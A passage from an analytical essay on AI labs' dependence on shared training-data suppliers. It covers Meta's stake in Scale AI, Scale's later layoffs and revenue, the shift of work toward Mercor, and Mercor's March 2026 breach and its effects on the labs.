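Scale said that it was investigating and that it had turned off public sharing for documents on its systems. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta didn't respond.

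The exposure required no action by Meta, whose own files were also accessible. Scale's promise to keep Meta out of customers' data would have done little to protect Google's manuals if anyone with a link could read them. A later breach at Mercor showed that a supplier can lose control of customer data even without a lab as part-owner.

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that Meta obtained a competitor's information through Scale. The reports from June 2025 describe what customers feared, and some of the most vivid warnings came from companies competing for Scale's customers, as Scale complained. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring because this kind of leak would be hard to detect. If Meta had started buying the same kind of data as Google, it might have learned of Google's plans from a former Scale employee or reached the same conclusion independently.

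## Did the labs become less dependent on shared suppliers?

The labs seem mostly to have swapped one shared supplier for others. Some of the work that left Scale probably went to Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In March 2026 hackers got into Mercor's systems, which put the labs' material at risk again, although no lab owned part of Mercor. Scale stayed in business, and it is unclear whether OpenAI and Google ever went back to it.

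### Scale after the deal

In July 2025, a month after the deal, Droege announced that Scale was laying off 200 full-time employees, about 14% of its staff. It also dropped 500 contractors, according to a San Francisco Chronicle story republished by Government Technology. The cuts centered on the generative AI division, which served the labs. Droege wrote in a memo that Scale had "ramped up our GenAI capacity too quickly" and created too many layers of management. That may be true, but losing customers would have added to the excess capacity, since the division had expected $200 million from Google in 2025.

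Yet Scale AI (2026) described 2025 as its best year so far, with record revenue and "over $1B in new business". The $1 billion probably refers to contracts signed, because Scale told Forbes that its revenue was slightly less than that (*Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal*, 2026). Scale gave Forbes a figure of $870 million for 2024, so revenue grew by at most 15%.

Other figures for 2024 suggest that Scale's revenue stayed flat or fell in 2025 rather than grew. A Scale spokesperson told CNBC in August 2025 that 2024 revenue was close to $1 billion, and Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion. The higher estimate is hard to believe if Forbes is right that Scale has brought in $2.5 billion since it was founded. Revenue of $1.4 billion in 2024 and nearly $1 billion in 2025 would leave only about $100 million for the company's first eight years. Kourabi and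 Patel may be counting revenue differently.

A record year for Scale doesn't show that the labs came back. If Google spent $100 million with Scale in 2025, half of what it had planned, and then left, Scale's revenue from everyone else would have had to rise from about $720 million to nearly $900 million. Meta could account for much of that increase, since it had promised to buy more, but Scale does not disclose how much Meta pays.

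Scale also has an applications business, which builds AI systems for businesses and governments. Its revenue more than doubled in the second half of 2025. The US Department of Defense awarded Scale two contracts in August and September 2025 worth almost $200 million in total, though the work may take several years. New business customers included the Mayo Clinic, BP and the insurer Allianz.

Forbes reports that Droege's first priority as Scale's chief executive was to move investment away from data labeling and toward applications. In May 2026 he was trying to convince people that Scale was more than a data annotation company, according to Axios' *Scale AI CEO Jason Droege pushes "reliability" reality*. Francis deSouza replaced him on August 10. DeSouza had been chief operating officer of Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to businesses. Scale expected applications to overtake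 data within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026), so data was still the larger business in mid-2026. DeSouza told Axios that the need for data labeling would keep growing.

But Scale kept cutting the part of the company that served the labs. On December 1, 2026, Estrada quoted deSouza on Scale's plans to deepen its work with the leading AI labs. Two days later, Business Insider reported layoffs in the frontier data team, which helps labs refine and test their models. Faisal, summarizing that report, says dozens of people lost their jobs. Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the company was still investing in the business and was restructuring the team to meet the current needs of labs and other customers. Scale had about 1,300 full-time employees in mid-2026, down from roughly 1,500 before the Meta deal.

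### Did OpenAI and Google come back?

Dennis Cinelli, then Scale's finance chief, told CNBC in November 2025 that Scale worked with "all the major AI labs and tech companies" and was "still in business with all our customers". He would not discuss individual customers. OpenAI had confirmed in June that it was phasing Scale out, so some work was still running five months later, OpenAI had changed its mind, or Cinelli was exaggerating. Scale's website listed Meta as a customer but not OpenAI, Google or xAI, and none of those three responded to CNBC.

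Cinelli also said that the data business had grown every month since the deal. Scale later said that this business had done best in the second half of 2025 and had become profitable. If so, other customers made up for whatever Google and OpenAI stopped spending. Those customers were not necessarily labs, since Scale also signed up ten robotics companies during the year and delivered more than 150,000 hours of data for robots and other physical machines.

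The later evidence is mixed. When it announced deSouza's appointment in July 2026, Scale AI (2026) claimed to support model development at "many of the major frontier labs", slightly weaker than Cinelli's "all". In December, Estrada named four Scale customers, of which only Meta was a frontier lab. Days later, Faisal listed OpenAI and Google among the labs that the frontier data team helps. This is the most direct evidence that they returned, but Faisal cites no source for it, and a reporter could easily have reused an old customer list.

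"Working with" a lab can also mean very little. For example, Scale has a partnership with Google Cloud to install AI systems in the Middle East, which doesn't require Google to send Scale any rubrics for training Gemini. Labs also use benchmarks that Scale helped to create, such as SWE-Bench Pro, to show what their new models can do. Cinelli's statement might be true of Google in one of these senses.

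The evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI and Google resumed buying training data from Scale. Scale probably does sell data to some frontier labs besides Meta, because its executives keep saying so and it would be reckless to do that if it were false. But neither OpenAI nor Google has confirmed returning, and Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that would do their work, which would be surprising if they were buying heavily again. DeSouza's years at Google don't help answer the question, because he worked in its cloud business.

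### Where the work went

Mercor was the most visible winner. It recruits specialists in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce expert data, and was already supplying OpenAI before the Meta deal. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing TechCrunch, reported that Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million in September. Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so customers were paying Mercor about $37.5 million a month by September.

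That figure overstates how much money Mercor kept, because it counts everything that customers pay. Mercor passes a large part of the money on to its experts and keeps a percentage. If the fee were 30%, for example, Mercor would have kept about $11 million of the $37.5 million.

SiliconANGLE suggests that Scale's former customers may have driven part of the growth. The timing fits, but demand for expert data was rising anyway, and the period begins three months before the Meta deal. A figure for early June would help separate the two causes.

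SiliconANGLE also names Surge AI as a fast-growing competitor of Scale. There is less evidence of how much Surge gained from Scale's troubles.

By April 2026 Mercor was valued at $10 billion, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all customers, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Meta owned 49% of Scale but still bought data from a supplier it shared with two of its main competitors. Labs that didn't own a stake in a data supplier were therefore unlikely to stop depending on shared ones.

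Mercor, in turn, relied heavily on AI model companies for revenue, according to financial documents reported in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein, July 2026). Losing one or two of these customers would hurt Mercor badly, which gives it a strong reason to protect their secrets but doesn't make it any better at keeping hackers out.

### The Mercor breach

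In late March 2026, hackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library that programs use to connect to language models, and used it to breach Mercor. Mercor confirmed the breach within days. According to Nolan, the breach may have exposed sensitive data about the company and its users.

Accounts of the breach tend to conflate two kinds of material. The first is personal information about people who work for Mercor or have applied to. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes a class action on behalf of more than 40,000 people. The second is material the labs gave Mercor or commissioned from it, such as instructions, rubrics and finished datasets. In early April OpenAI was still investigating whether the breach had affected its proprietary data, so The Next Web's claim that the attack exposed the methods used to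 train leading models goes further than the public evidence supports.

Some reports put the amount of data at up to four terabytes, but that figure is a poor guide to what the labs lost. Mercor records its interviews with candidates, and video takes up far more space than text. Ten thousand rubrics of five kilobytes each would fill 50 megabytes, about one eighty-thousandth of the total. The thieves could therefore have taken all four terabytes without getting anything useful to a competing lab, but copying a lab's most valuable rubrics could have taken them only a few seconds.

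Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. According to Benzinga, Wired first reported the pause, citing two sources, and also reported that other labs were reconsidering their relationships with Mercor. A Meta spokesman later confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal and said Meta was investigating, according to an extract from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Next Web reports that Anthropic was also investigating, though Anthropic declined to comment to the Journal.

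OpenAI kept its Mercor projects running while it investigated the breach, which it said had not affected its users' data. That statement doesn't cover the material OpenAI uses to train its models, which is what a competitor would want.

Mercor's contractors filed at least seven class actions within weeks, according to Bindley (2026) in the Journal's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*. Beyond the breach, plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, and that it used recorded job interviews to train AI models. Mercor said it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits.

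Another allegation is that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies may own, which would bring those companies' secrets into the labs. For example, a banker who writes tasks for Mercor in the evenings might base one on a spreadsheet from work, and the bank's methods would end up in a lab's training data. Nobody has proved that this happened, but people have an obvious temptation to reuse material from work when a supplier pays them for realistic examples of their jobs.

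As of December 2026, it is unclear whether Meta has gone back to Mercor or what the labs' investigations found. Mercor evidently survived, since Weinberg and Hornstein still described it in July as fast-growing and dependent on the big AI companies, though the documents they saw may cover months before the breach.

### A thief or a part-owner

Google feared that Meta would learn Google's plans through Scale. The breach at Mercor posed a different risk to the labs, and it is not obvious which is worse.

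A thief can copy files in bulk and sell them to anyone, including a lab in another country or several labs at once. A part-owner is one known company, and contracts and conflict rules limit what it can legally get, though they protect files better than they protect what a director remembers. Theft is therefore a bigger threat than part-ownership to a lab's rubrics and test questions, but a smaller one to its plans.

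Theft is also easier to notice than a leak to a part-owner, at least when the victim discovers and announces it. After the Mercor breach, a lab could check which projects it had there, throw out tests that might have leaked and write new ones. If a part-owner learned something at a board meeting, nothing would prompt the lab to take those steps, and the part-owner could learn more at the next meeting.

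Dividing work among several suppliers helps protect a lab when a rival buys into one of them, but it helps less against theft. If a rival buys into one of a lab's twelve suppliers, the lab can drop that one and keep the other eleven. But having more suppliers also gives thieves more places to break into. If each supplier independently has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, a lab with one supplier has a 5% chance of exposing everything. A lab that divides its work equally among twelve has a 46% chance of at least one breach, though each breach would expose only a twelfth of its material. On average the two labs lose the same amount, but the second is much less likely to lose everything.

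The LiteLLM attack is a reason to doubt that breaches at different suppliers are independent. Many companies use the library, so one piece of malicious code could have let hackers into several suppliers in the same week.

OpenAI stayed with Mercor after hackers broke in, even though it had left Scale, where nobody has shown that Meta obtained anything. But a supplier can fix a security hole, whereas Meta's stake in Scale was permanent. Leaving Mercor also wouldn't have recovered anything the hackers took, and OpenAI probably needed Mercor more by then than it had needed Scale in 2025. Meta could pause its work with Mercor more easily because it still had Scale, which may be the clearest practical benefit of its stake.

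A supplier's other customers are another source of risk. In December 2026, Max Fenkell of Scale argued in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* that training data carries "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it" and therefore shows where American AI is heading. He was explaining why Scale refuses to sell data to Chinese labs, a policy that Scale says has cost it revenue. The policy sets Scale apart from Surge, if Kourabi and Patel are right about Surge's Chinese customers. Fenkell's argument is also a reason for labs to care who owns their data supplier, as Google reportedly did in June 2025.

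### Bringing the work in-house

A lab could avoid all of these risks by doing its own data labeling. Faisal writes that the biggest labs are moving more of their data work in-house, but gives no figures. OpenAI has no reliable public figure for its total spending on human data or the share it handles itself. Garrett Lord's 2025 estimate of $1 billion a year was for leading labs in general.

OpenAI already does part of the suppliers' job itself, and its private platform, Feather, may offer some protection against a breach like Mercor's. If contractors do all their work on the lab's own software, a hacker who breaks into the supplier won't find the prompts, the model's answers or the finished rubrics, though the contractors' personal details would still be at risk.

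Recruitment is harder to bring in-house because the labs' needs change quickly. A lab might want 200 tax accountants for six weeks and then none for the rest of the year. If it employed them permanently, it would pay them for about 46 weeks with no tax work. If it hired them for only six weeks, it would need recruiters who could quickly find and test 200 accountants, and then do the same for, say, kidney specialists. A shared supplier can spread the cost of recruiting by sending the accountants to another lab when the first no longer needs them.

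Hiring the accountants directly also wouldn't stop them from taking what they had learned to another lab, unless the first lab paid them not to work for anyone else.
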